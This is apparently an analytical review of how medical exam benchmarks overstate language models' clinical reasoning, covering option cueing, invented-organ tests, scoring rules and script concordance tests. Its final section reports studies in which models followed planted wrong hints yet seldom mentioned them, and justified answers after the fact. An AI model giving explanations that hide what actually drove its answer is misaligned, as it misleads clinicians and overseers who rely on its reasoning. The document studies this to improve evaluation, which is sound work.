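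A model's ReAcc can never exceed its score on the hardest version, so a single hard version can make the figures look alarming. GPT-5-mini did worst on the version without the key, scoring 64.1%. Without that version, its ReAcc rises to 72.4% and its ReCon to 82.7%. Its mistakes also cluster on the same questions. If they fell at random, it would get all seven versions right only about 30% of the time. So a strong model usually keeps its answer when the format changes, while a small one often does not.

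### Why the gaps differ so much

Two studies, one by Cocchieri and colleagues and the other by Nananukul and Kejriwal, tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B on MedQA and MedMCQA. This overlap lets us test some of the possible explanations.

| Model and benchmark | With options, Cocchieri and colleagues | With options, Nananukul and Kejriwal | Without options, Cocchieri and colleagues | Without options, Nananukul and Kejriwal |
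|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, MedQA | 91.8% | 90.6% | 89.6% | 68.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MedQA | 85.8% | 85.3% | 83.9% | 62.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MedMCQA | 76.6% | 75.5% | 69.8% | 42.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MedMCQA | 70.8% | 68.8% | 65.2% | 34.5% |

The two experiments' results differ by at most 2 points with answer options, but by 21 to 31 points without them. Both experiments used the same models, so the models' age or strength cannot explain the larger gap.

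Removing unsuitable questions explains almost none of the difference between the two experiments on MedQA, where GPT-4.1 rejected only 14 of 1,273 questions. Even if GPT-OSS-120B had failed all 14 in Nananukul and Kejriwal's experiment, leaving them out would raise its score by less than a point. Filtering matters more on MedMCQA, where GPT-4.1 rejected more than a quarter of the questions. But even if GPT-OSS-120B had failed every question of that kind in the same experiment, its score on the rest would be about 59%, well short of 69.8%.

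Without its options, a question may have several good answers or none. Nananukul and Kejriwal describe no step for removing or rewording such questions. One MedMCQA question in their set reads "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is", which nobody can answer without a list. In the NBME experiment, physicians rejected 29 of 100 licensing questions as too ambiguous to mark without options, even after rewording. If a similar share of MedQA is ambiguous, this could account for much of the average 29-point drop in scores on that benchmark. Some of those ambiguous questions must still have been answerable, because GPT-5.6 Luna scored 76.5% on MedQA without options, and only about 71% of the questions would be unambiguous.

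GPT-4.1 rejected 1% of the MedQA questions, while the NBME's physicians rejected 29% of similar ones, so many ambiguous questions probably stayed in the set that Cocchieri and colleagues used. Yet their strong models lost only 2 to 4 points on MedQA without the options, probably because the grader was given the four options and looked for one that matched the written answer. If a model wrote "an antibiotic" and only one option was an antibiotic, this grader could credit the answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal's grader was given only the question, the keyed answer and the model's answer, so it would probably reject "an antibiotic" if the key named a particular drug. Leniency towards vague answers may also be why small models seemed to improve without options.

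Grading was also a problem in the other two experiments. In the Polish study, a language model accepted 270 of 743 open answers and medical experts accepted 220. A senior physician reviewed 74 disagreements and found that some answers addressed a different but valid reading of the question and others were less specific than the answer key. Bajwa and colleagues judged 17 of Gemini 3 Pro's 18 open errors to be clinically reasonable alternatives. Counting those as correct would raise its open score to 99%, above its score with options, but equally lenient grading would probably raise the score with options too.

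**Written reasoning.** The models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested also wrote much less when they had no options. In the cost records, which count the tokens (word fragments) a model reads and writes, the models averaged about 2,200 tokens per question with options and about 700 without. The two MedGemma models used only about 180 and 210 tokens per open question, and the question itself took up much of that. They also had the largest losses, 37.6 and 40.0 points.

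Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that models with medical training rely more on the options. It seems at least as likely that the MedGemma models did badly because they answered without reasoning through the case. When Cocchieri and colleagues told MedGemma-4B to think step by step in both formats, it scored 73.0% on open MedQA questions, compared with 43.1% in Nananukul and Kejriwal's experiment. Cocchieri and colleagues also graded more leniently, which probably explains part of the difference.

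The gain from answer options is the difference between a model's scores with and without them, so errors in the multiple-choice score can also distort it. Lasik and colleagues found that an earlier evaluation of Polish examinations had included a sample answer in its instructions, which drew models towards that letter. They simplified the instructions and, where possible, made the software accept only permitted answers. Meditron3-70B, a medical model, rose from 16.8% to 55.8%, and Qwen3.5-9B from 42.9% to 63.1%. With the old instructions, the options would have seemed to give these models almost no benefit.

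**Model strength.** Differences between models account for some of the variation. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's experiment, the larger model from each provider led the smaller one by an average of 10.1 points with options and 13.4 without. It is less clear that newer models depend less on options. Qwen 3.5 9B, from 2026, lost 36.8 points without them, compared with 32.6 for the older Llama 3.1 8B, though Qwen also used about 90% fewer tokens when it had no options.

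Strong models probably lose an amount of accuracy between the two sets of results when the options are removed from a well-posed question. The smaller losses come from a grader that could still see the options, and the larger ones from questions that nobody had checked for ambiguity and from models that reasoned less. This would put the loss for GPT-OSS-120B on MedQA between 2 and 22 points, which includes the 15 points students lost in the NBME experiment.

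### What happens to the rankings

The twelve models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested rank in much the same order with and without answer options. The top four keep their places, but without options MedGemma 27B falls from fifth to eighth and GPT-OSS-20B rises from tenth to seventh. Scores in the two formats correlate at 0.90, close to the 0.92 that Hift cites for students. The correlation is high partly because the models' scores vary widely, from 63% to 90% with options.

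Open-ended questions can distinguish top models that score the same on multiple choice. GPT-5.6 Luna and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus both scored 94.66% on MedQA. Without options, they scored 76.5% and 70.2%, a difference too large to attribute to chance on 1,273 questions. GPT-5.6 Luna may know more medicine, be better at guessing the intended meaning of ambiguous questions, or phrase its answers more like the answer key. A developer who wants to measure medical knowledge would need to rule out the last two explanations.

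### Choosing an answer without seeing the question

Researchers can also hide the question and show the model only the answer options. Singh and colleagues masked increasing amounts of each question stem. With the whole stem hidden, GPT-4o still chose the right answer 37.34% of the time, and the three models averaged 6.70 points above chance. On the open-ended versions, they scored close to zero, as expected, because they had neither a question nor options to work from.

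Cocchieri and colleagues ran a similar test on the three models with the highest reliability scores. Random guessing would give 25%.

| Model, shown only the options | MedQA | MedMCQA | MMLU, medical subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 44.1% | 41.4% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.8% | 39.0% | 52.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.0% | 36.6% | 48.4% |

By the earlier formula for guessing, a model would score 44.1% on four-option questions if it knew the answers to about a quarter of them and guessed at random on the rest.

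Answer options can reveal a lot about a question that isn't shown. Anyone who sees only the four options of the gout question can tell that the patient has a painful joint. A guesser might also infer that the answer is probably gout or pseudogout because both are listed, which raises the chance of guessing correctly from one in four to about one in two. Models may make similar inferences, or they may have memorized the question from their training text.

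Two checks by Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that models reconstruct questions from the answer options more by inference than from memory. In the first, they had another language model judge how the reconstruction was possible in 120 successful cases. It found that the options and ordinary textbook knowledge were enough in 107 of them, and that no reconstruction reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. This check is weak because the researchers had told the models not to invent patient details. In the second, they gave models the first half of each of 180 questions and asked for the rest. Naming the benchmark the question came from made no difference to how closely the models matched the real text.

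Answer options can raise a model's score only on questions it would otherwise miss, so an options-only score of 44% does not mean that the options supply 44 points of a 94% score. GPT-5-mini missed about 10% of the MedQA questions in open form. If the options let it answer 44% of those correctly, it would gain 4.4 points, and it actually gained 4.3. The close match is partly luck, since the other two models gained less than this calculation predicts. Still, a model that is good at exploiting options can gain little from them if it has few wrong answers to correct.

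### Questions about an organ that does not exist

A model that works out a missing question from its options is still using medical knowledge. In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) invented an organ, the Glianorex, to rule out the use of such knowledge as far as they could. A physician wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this into a textbook of about 35,000 words, then wrote four-option questions from it, 488 in all, and translated them into French. Models could not have learned the answers in training.

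The fourteen models tested averaged 63.8%. Two physicians who had not read the textbooks each answered 100 of the English questions and scored 27%, about what guessing would give. In a further test, DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.1% with the full question and 46.5% with only the options. Asking it to reason step by step made almost no difference to its full-question score (70.3%).

The questions must have contained clues, since nothing else could have raised a score above 25%. The result's relevance to the benchmarks depends on whether real examination questions contain the same clues, and there are several reasons to think that some of the clues came from having a model write the questions.

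- **Style.** When a model writes a question from a textbook passage, the passage gives it a detailed right answer, and it has to make up the wrong ones. The wrong options may therefore come out more generic. DeepSeek-V3's written reasoning included the remark that highly specific answers "are often correct when other choices are generic". In another case it preferred option D because it looked the most "constructed". Griot and colleagues had shuffled the options, and they found no sign that DeepSeek-V3 favoured longer or shorter answers, but specificity is harder to control than length.
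- **Analogy with real medicine.** DeepSeek-V3 sometimes assumed that an invented autoimmune disease would behave like a real one, and this occasionally led it to the right answer. Doctors reason by analogy too. The two physicians, however, said that the unfamiliar terms had left them mostly guessing.
- **Shared habits.** The writers and the test-takers were the same kind of program, and GPT-4 Turbo was both. An answer that one language model finds natural to write may seem likely to another for reasons that a doctor cannot see.

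Griot and colleagues had two different language models write the questions to check that the results did not depend on one model. This does not remove habits that both models share. They accept that some bias from machine-written questions may remain, but think it unlikely to explain the whole gap because the physicians scored so low. However, the physicians' low scores show only that people could not find the clues, as we would expect if the clues lay in habits that language models share.

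The experiment therefore shows that a model can score 64% on machine-written questions without knowing the subject. It is weaker evidence about examinations that professional editors have checked for clues. The options-only scores on MedQA are better evidence about such examinations. They are lower, at 39% to 44%, even though real medical knowledge can help with those questions.

Griot and colleagues also found that models with higher MedQA scores tended to do better on the English Glianorex questions (R² = 0.60, so one score accounts for 60% of the variation in the other). They suggest that some of the progress on medical benchmarks may come from better pattern recognition. But larger models are better at many things, including drawing sensible inferences from an unfamiliar text, so the correlation cannot show how much of the MedQA gain comes from pattern recognition.

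### Which findings hold for 2026 models

Most of the models in these experiments are out of date. All eleven models Cocchieri and colleagues tested are from 2025 or earlier, and Gemini 3 Pro is from November 2025. Only Nananukul and Kejriwal, and Lasik and colleagues, tested models from 2026.

| Finding | Newest model behind it | Result on 2026 models |
|---|---|---|
| Scores fall without options | GPT-5.6 Luna, July 2026 | Repeated: six models lost 24 to 37 points |
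| Small models do better without options | MedGemma-4B, May 2025 | Contradicted: Qwen 3.5 9B lost 37 points |
| Models beat chance when they see only the options | GPT-5-mini, August 2025 | No direct repeat, but two models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions from the options |
| Models lose more than people on the same questions | GPT-4o, 2024 | No repeat |
| Models score far above chance on an invented organ | DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 | No repeat |

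The critics' case lacks an important comparison with people. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's 2026 study, models lost more points without the answer options than students usually do, but nobody gave students the same unfiltered questions. Students would also have failed a question that required guessing which true statement about a molar the examiner had in mind.

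## Plausibility: the best option listed and the answer most likely to be right

An answer can easily be the best of four options and still be unlikely to be right, and a multiple-choice score does not show when this has happened.

### Relative and absolute plausibility

The absolute plausibility of an answer is the probability that it is right given the case, judged against all possible answers. We can write this as P(*d*) for a diagnosis *d*. Relative plausibility compares *d* only with the other options on the list *L*:

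relative plausibility of *d* = P(*d*) / P(*L*)

Here P(*L*) is the sum of the absolute plausibilities of the listed options, which is the probability that the right answer is on the list. Dividing every option's plausibility by P(*L*) doesn't change their order, so a model picks the same option by either measure, and we can't infer P(*L*) from its choice. A student who trusts the examiners can take P(*L*) to be 1, because one of the options must be right, but a doctor has no guarantee that the right diagnosis is among the first four that come to mind.

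A model gets a closed question right when it gives the key a higher probability than any other listed option, but it gets an open question right only when it gives the key a higher probability than any other answer. Suppose the man with the painful toe has just arrived and nobody has taken fluid from the joint yet. A model puts most of its probability on cellulitis (a skin infection), which the examiners did not list.

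| Diagnosis | On the list? | Absolute plausibility | Relative plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cellulitis | No | 60% | – |
| Gout (the key) | Yes | 15% | 60% |
| Septic arthritis | Yes | 5% | 20% |
| Pseudogout | Yes | 3% | 12% |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | Yes | 2% | 8% |
| All other diagnoses | No | 15% | – |

The model picks gout and earns full marks, although it gives gout only a 15% probability. If the question were open-ended, it would answer "cellulitis" and score nothing. On a ward, it would suggest antibiotics for a skin infection the man does not have.

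This is positive cueing, described in terms of probabilities. The model's inference is reasonable, since the absence of cellulitis from the list is good evidence that the examiners had something else in mind. But the mark can mislead anyone who uses it to judge how the model would do on a ward, where that clue does not exist. The drop in a model's score when researchers remove the options is a rough guide to how often cueing happens, though it is affected by the ambiguous questions and lenient grading that made those drops vary so much.

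### Certainty and danger

Even when the key is the model's first choice overall, a single mark doesn't show how sure the model was. If the key is gout, a model that gives gout 97% and pseudogout 3% earns the same mark as one that gives gout 51% and pseudogout 49%.

Over many questions, the difference does show up in the total score. If both models' probabilities are well calibrated, so that answers rated at 51% are right 51% of the time, the first model will get about 97 of 100 such questions right and the second about 51. A benchmark score therefore carries some information about average certainty, but a doctor consulting the model about one patient needs to know whether this particular answer is one of the near-certain ones.

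A benchmark could capture the difference between the two models by scoring their probabilities. The Brier score, for example, adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. On the gout question, the first model would score 0.03² + 0.03² = 0.0018 and the second 0.49² + 0.49² = 0.48. This requires a model that reports probabilities, as decision models do, but models answer the four benchmarks in the first section with a letter or a word.

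Marks also don't reflect how much harm a wrong answer would do. For example, a question might describe a woman with a simple bladder infection and a severe penicillin allergy, with the antibiotic nitrofurantoin as the keyed answer. A candidate would lose one mark for picking trimethoprim, which risks a few more days of discomfort in a town where many bacteria resist it, and the same mark for picking amoxicillin, a penicillin that risks killing her.

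Doctors take harm into account, so the most plausible diagnosis is often not the one that decides what they do next. A doctor who puts the chance of infection in a hot joint at 5% will usually still draw fluid from it, because an untreated infection can destroy the joint within days. Removing the options from a question doesn't make its scoring account for harm, because an open question with one reference answer also penalizes every mistake equally.

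### Replacing the right answer with "none of the other answers"

One way to test whether a model judges each option on its merits is to remove the correct one. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct answer in each with "None of the other answers". After a clinician checked that the new option was correct, 68 questions remained. Six models answered both versions of these questions, with instructions to reason step by step.

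| Model | Original questions | Key replaced | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.65% | 83.82% | 8.82 |
| o3-mini | 95.59% | 79.41% | 16.18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.24% | 61.76% | 26.47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.65% | 58.82% | 33.82 |
| GPT-4o | 85.29% | 48.53% | 36.76 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.88% | 42.65% | 38.24 |

These figures come from the paper's table. In the text, Bedi and colleagues assign the drops for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o to the wrong models, and only the drops in the table match the scores. They also call the drops relative, but the figures are percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B lost 26 of its 55 right answers, a relative drop of nearly half.

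Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions of a question require the same clinical reasoning, so a model that reasons should do equally well on both. They take the drop as a sign that the models were matching familiar patterns.

One reply is that the two versions set different tasks. Multiple-choice examinations ask for the single best answer, a convention that *Accuracy of script concordance tests in fourth-year medical students* contrasts with scoring by agreement with experts, so candidates only have to rank the options. To choose "none of the other answers", they have to judge that the best remaining option isn't good enough, which is a judgement of absolute plausibility. In Bedi and colleagues' example, the original correct answer was "Reassurance". Once that is removed, a candidate who has learned to pick the best listed option may well choose a test or treatment that the patient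 does not need.

The reply has some merit, but simple arithmetic limits it. Suppose a model gives the key a higher probability, P(*k*), than any distractor. After the replacement, the probability that none of the other answers is right is at least P(*k*), because it includes the chance that the right answer is the missing key or one that was never listed. That is still higher than the probability of any distractor. So a model that read the new option literally, and whose probabilities stayed the same, would still get every question right that it got right before.

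The models lost marks, so at least one of those two conditions failed. Either they did not take the new option at face value, as the convention would lead us to expect, or their probabilities changed when the correct answer was no longer listed. The second possibility is another case of cueing. If a model produces "reassurance" as an answer only when the word is listed, it has no basis for rejecting the other options when the word is removed. Bedi and colleagues call something close to this pattern matching, though "recognition" describes it better. Medical students also rely on it.

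The convention cannot be the whole explanation either, because a model that followed it strictly would never have chosen "none of the other answers" and would have scored zero. Even Llama-3.3-70B chose it on 43% of the questions. Scores fell least for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models tested that had been trained to reason at length before answering. That fits the idea that checking each option separately helps, but it doesn't show which of the two conditions had failed in the other models.

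The results are harder to interpret because "None of the other answers" was right in every altered question, and a model that always chose it would have scored 100%. A fairer test would mix in questions where that option is wrong. Nobody gave the altered questions to doctors or students, so we do not know whether people who reason well would keep their scores. The estimates are also rough because there were only 68 questions. The confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1 is about 3 to 19 points.

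The models all date from early 2025 or before, but the weakness did not disappear immediately afterwards. In the ReMedQA experiments, a similar alteration was also the hardest version for GPT-5-mini. Whatever its cause, the weakness matters in practice because a doctor may well ask a model to choose between two diagnoses when the patient has a third.

### Final diagnosis and differential diagnosis

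If a differential diagnosis is a list of conditions with their absolute plausibilities, the natural next test is to ask models for one. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 published cases from the *MSD Manual*, a medical reference work. The models received each case in stages, with the earlier parts kept in view. They answered questions about the differential diagnosis, then about which tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment.

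When the results came out in April, Mass General Brigham reported in a press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, that all the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle too early on a single answer, while doctors keep several possibilities open.

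Much of that contrast comes from the scoring. The questions were "select all that apply." The models answered in free text, and medical students matched each answer to the manual's list of options. A model got full credit only if it named every correct option and no incorrect one. The failure rate is the share of questions without full credit, so a list missing one condition counts as a failure, just like a list with nothing right. The 90% for final diagnosis seems to be an accuracy figure, which gives credit for partly right answers, so it is on a different scale from the failure rate.

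Other reports make it possible to compare both tasks on the same scale. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports a failure rate below 40% for final diagnosis by the strict measure. Peter Attia's *clinical performance of ai models*, a commentary on the study, reports accuracy of around 75% for differential diagnosis by the lenient measure.

| Measure | Differential diagnosis | Final diagnosis |
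|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with credit for partly right answers | About 75% | Roughly 85% to 95% |
| Questions answered fully correctly | Under 20% | Over 60% |

The models were worse at differential diagnosis on both scales, by 10 to 20 points on one and more than 40 on the other. In Rao and colleagues' regression on question-level accuracy, the two tasks differ by 21 points.

All-or-nothing scoring lowers scores most on long lists. If a question lists six conditions and a model judges each one correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole list right 0.75⁶ = 18% of the time. Real judgements are not independent and the lists vary in length, but the example illustrates how a model can fail more than 80% of the time and still judge individual conditions fairly well.

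The earlier *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow* (Rao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a more forgiving scoring rule on the same series of cases, with one point for each correct decision about an option. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, scored 60.3% on differential diagnosis and 76.9% on final diagnosis. This gap of about 17 points is similar to the 2026 gap with partial credit, which suggests that the gap is real and has lasted while scores on both tasks rose.

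Even a lasting gap need not reflect a fault in reasoning. The differential questions in these cases come before any test results, when the model has only the history and the physical examination, and anyone should do worse with less information. Ajmal, Roy and colleagues (2026) showed in *CLExEval* that this effect can be large. When clinicians removed clues step by step from 40 cases of rare disease, the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, fell from 95.0% to 32.5%. Researchers would have to give doctors the same questions to tell a weakness in the models from the ordinary difficulty of an unfinished case. Rao and colleagues say they did not design their study to compare models with clinicians.

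The claim that models settle too early is even harder to support from these scores. In the differential questions, the model must identify which of several conditions the doctor cannot yet rule out. The failure rate counts both ruling out a condition that should stay, which would be settling too early, and keeping one that should go. The right answer also depends on how unlikely a condition had to be before the case writers ruled it out. Good doctors would disagree about whether to rule out a condition with a 3% chance of being right.

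Rao and colleagues also introduced a new measure, the PrIME-LLM score, to bring out uneven performance. They plot a model's accuracy on five kinds of question along five axes, join the points, and divide the area by that of a perfect model. The formula works out as

score = (*a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₂*a*₃ + *a*₃*a*₄ + *a*₄*a*₅ + *a*₅*a*₁) / 5

where *a*₁ to *a*₅ are the five accuracies. For a model equally good at everything, this is simply accuracy squared. Overall accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, which gives 0.66 to 0.81 when squared, and the published PrIME-LLM scores run from 0.64 to 0.78. Most of the wider spread therefore comes from squaring. The two measures rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98, so the new score adds little about which model is better.

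Rao and colleagues left optional reasoning settings off, which probably lowered the scores of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The cases are freely available online, and Susana Manso García, a general practitioner quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* (2026), points out that the models may have seen them in training. That could have raised their scores. She also notes that marking by medical students brings in some subjectivity.

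Brodeur and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in the same month, using a different scoring rule. In a *Science* paper covered by epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), they found that OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks. One task used 143 difficult published cases and checked whether the model's differential included the correct diagnosis. A longer list can only help under that rule, whereas every extra condition is a risk under Rao and colleagues' rule. Rao and colleagues also tested o1, and like all the other models it failed more than 80% of their differential questions.

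The blogger allenlimd notes in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that five of the six experiments by Brodeur and colleagues compared the model with physicians who had answered different cases in earlier studies. The sixth compared the model and physicians directly on emergency patients. At triage, when information was scarcest, the model scored 67% and two attending physicians scored 50% to 55%. By admission, the difference was no longer significant. Only two physicians took part, so this is weak evidence against the idea that models are weakest, compared with doctors, at the start of a case.

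### Script concordance tests

A differential diagnosis changes as findings come in, and medical educators have a format for testing that change directly. A script concordance test gives a short case, a hypothesis and one new finding, and asks how the finding should alter the hypothesis. In the gout case, the hypothesis might be that the joint is infected, and the new finding that the man has no fever. The candidate answers on a five-point scale:

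- −2: much less likely
- −1: less likely
- 0: no change
- +1: more likely
- +2: much more likely

There is no single key. A panel of experienced doctors answers the same questions, and candidates earn credit according to how many of the panel agree with them. Under the usual rule,

credit for a rating = panel members who chose it / panel members who chose the most popular rating

Suppose 15 doctors rate the absence of fever. Nine choose −1 because infection usually causes fever, five choose 0 because many patients with an infected joint have no fever, and one chooses −2. A candidate earns full credit for −1, 0.56 for 0 and 0.11 for −2.

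The format isolates one part of reasoning about plausibility, which is how much a new finding changes the odds of a hypothesis. By Bayes' rule, the finding multiplies those odds by a factor that depends on how much more common the finding is when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. If the chance of infection is 20%, the odds are 0.25, and if the absence of fever multiplies them by 0.7, they fall to 0.175, which is a chance of about 15%. The rating depends on that factor and not on the starting probability, so a candidate who began with a chance of 60% could still give the right rating. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, describe the format as a test of data interpretation, one step in clinical reasoning.

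There is some evidence that scores on these tests reflect clinical experience. *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009) reports results for 155 people. Medical students averaged 51.6, trainee specialists 71.2 and specialists 76.7. This is encouraging, but specialists might score well partly because they share the panel's habits, whether or not those habits are right. The scoring does not check answers against what happened to patients.

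In 2025, McCoy and colleagues used the format to build a benchmark for language models. They collected 750 questions in several specialities from ten sets, nine of which were previously unreleased. For these questions, 1,070 students, 193 trainee doctors and 300 senior doctors had already provided answers. In the first version of the paper, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, GPT-4o did best of four models with 63.6%. The published version covered ten models, and according to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 led with 67.8%, ahead of GPT-4o at 63.9%, o1-preview at 58.2%, DeepSeek R1 at 55.5% and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 52.1%. The models matched or beat students on several of the sets but did not match senior trainees or attending physicians.

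McCoy and colleagues traced much of the shortfall to overconfidence. The models chose extreme ratings too often and too rarely recognised that a finding should not change the probability. Models trained to reason at length were especially prone to this, and PcMED Project suggests that such training may make a model less flexible under uncertainty. The scores only partly support this, because o3, a reasoning model, scored highest. DeepSeek-R1 did worse here than GPT-4o, although in the experiment by Bedi and colleagues it lost the fewest points and GPT-4o lost 37. Rejecting a set of wrong options seems to be a different skill from judging how much a finding should change a probability.

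Part of the overconfidence may come from how models use the scale. In the example above, a model that answers "much less likely" earns 0.11 because it overstates how much the absence of fever lowers the likelihood of infection, even though the direction is right. This could be a real error about the evidence or a different interpretation of "much", and the score doesn't distinguish the two. Conversely, a candidate who stays near the middle of the scale can earn partial credit without weighing the findings carefully.

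The newest of these models date from the first half of 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to how current models would do. Warner and colleagues have since included the questions in *Medmarks*, which makes the test easy to repeat on newer models. Building a new test of this kind takes more work because it needs a panel of specialists. *ER-Reason* (2025), a benchmark of emergency cases, used only three physicians for this reason. With a panel of three, the usual scoring rule gives at least half a mark to an answer that matches one doctor's unusual opinion.

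### The ranking behind an open answer

Open questions are far cheaper than expert panels, and they fix the problem in the cellulitis example. Without a list of options, the model scores only if it assigns the highest probability to the correct answer, so a correct diagnosis rated at 15%, behind another at 60%, earns nothing. In this sense, one open answer restores absolute plausibility. It doesn't show how high that plausibility is, because an answer at 20% can still come first if the remaining probability is spread across many others.

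It also doesn't show what came second. Suppose four models answer an open version of the gout question, again before anyone has examined the joint fluid.

| Model | Gout | Septic arthritis | Written answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 2% | Gout | 1 |
| B | 48% | 45% | Gout | 1 |
| C | 45% | 48% | Septic arthritis | 0 |
| D | 1% | 95% | Septic arthritis | 0 |

Models B and C give almost the same figures, and a doctor who saw either set would test the joint for infection at once, but only B gets the mark. Model A gets the same mark as B, although B's figures would justify much more urgency about infection. Model D almost rules out the right diagnosis and scores the same as C, which ranks it a close second.

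Experiments suggest that the right answer is often just below the top of a model's list. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Differential-Diagnosis Lists Generated by Generative Pretrained Transformer 3 Chatbot*, a study of an early version of ChatGPT, the correct diagnosis was in the model's list of ten in more than 90% of cases but first in only a little over half. Grading only the first answer would have given no credit for correct diagnoses ranked lower, which is a reason to ask for a ranked list.

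Ajmal and colleagues compared models' written reasoning with their final answers and reported that a correct diagnosis appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer at a rate of 68.6%. In one case, a small medical model called HuatuoGPT-o1-8B noted signs of pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of a newborn's stomach, but answered duodenal atresia, a blockage slightly further along. A grader who saw only the answer would not know that the model had noted those signs.

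## Intermediate reasoning: right answers reached by wrong steps

In the case of the newborn, a model wrote down signs of the right diagnosis and then gave the wrong one. A model can also give the right diagnosis with an explanation that contains a false step. A grader who reads only the answer, whether a letter or a written word, will give that response full marks.

### The answer, the written reasoning and the computation

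The answer is the letter or diagnosis that is graded. The written reasoning, also called a chain of thought or a reasoning trace, is the text in which a model sets out its steps. The computation is the arithmetic inside the model that produces both. In *Critique of impure reason*, Sim and Chen (2025) distinguish the "reasoning outcome", or conclusion, from the "reasoning behaviour", the flow of logic leading to it, and complain that most studies of medical models measure only the outcome.

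A model's written reasoning is also output, so reading it doesn't reliably show how the model reached its answer. The model writes one token at a time, and the text so far becomes part of the input for the next token. Written steps can therefore influence the answer, but nothing in the process forces them to describe the computation that produced it. In the gout question, the model might settle on gout from the big toe and the diuretic alone, then write about needle-shaped crystals because textbooks explain gout that way. That explanation would be medically correct but would misdescribe how the model got the answer.

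Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it reports what the model's computation relied on. They cannot inspect the computation of commercial models, so they change the input and check whether the answer changes. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 100 MedQA questions with three models from 2025: ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

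One experiment blanked out the model's reasoning steps one at a time and reran the model each time. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. The other steps may still have contributed, because a good vignette contains several findings that point to the same diagnosis, and a sound reasoner who loses one of them should usually still reach it.

Afolabi and colleagues also report that removing steps improved predictions more often than it harmed them, but they were comparing the share of wrong answers that a removal repaired with the share of right answers that it spoiled. ChatGPT-5 got 92 questions right and 8 wrong, and their figures imply that a removal spoiled about 5% of the right answers and repaired about a third of the wrong ones. A removal therefore spoiled about five answers and repaired about three, so the model's accuracy fell by two points. Wrong answers are also often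 ones the model is unsure of, and these may change on any new run, even if no steps are removed.

Their experiment with hints is stronger evidence. They added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to each question. When the hint was wrong, Gemini followed it 85% of the time, Claude 80% and ChatGPT 74%. The hint was the only thing that changed, so it must have caused most of these answers. Yet ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned it in their explanations, and Claude did so about half the time. The program that searched the explanations may have missed subtle mentions of the hint, but it would have had to miss a great many to change the result. However, the models showed almost no pull towards B when the right answer to every worked example before a question was B.

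*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes similar findings about language models in general. Turpin and colleagues (2023) steered models' answers with irrelevant features that the models never mentioned in their explanations. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found that models also justified answers after the fact under ordinary prompts, at rates that varied widely between models.

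*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that in clinical questions, the explanations behind correct answers often had less causal influence on the answer than the explanations behind wrong ones. The figures for ChatGPT-5 show the same pattern. Question difficulty may explain much of it. A model can answer an easy question without its written steps, so removing them changes nothing, whereas removing them on a hard question can easily change the answer. If this explanation is right, tests that remove steps partly measure how hard the question was.

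### What a right answer tells us about the reasoning

Bayes' rule shows how far we can infer sound reasoning from a right answer. Let *s* be the share of questions on which the model reasons soundly, and *u* the chance that unsound reasoning reaches the right answer anyway. If sound reasoning always succeeds, then

P(sound | right answer) = *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*u*)

Suppose a model reasons soundly on 60% of questions. On the rest, it still reaches the right answer 40% of the time when given answer options and 10% of the time without them.

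| Out of 100 questions | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning, right answer | 60 | 60 |
| Unsound reasoning, right answer | 16 | 4 |
| Unsound reasoning, wrong answer | 24 | 36 |
| Score | 76% | 64% |
| Right answers that came from sound reasoning | 60/76 = 79% | 60/64 = 94% |

Removing the options cuts the number of lucky right answers from 16 to 4, so each right answer is better evidence of sound reasoning. But a grader still cannot tell which 4 of the 64 right answers were lucky, because the answers do not show the steps behind them.

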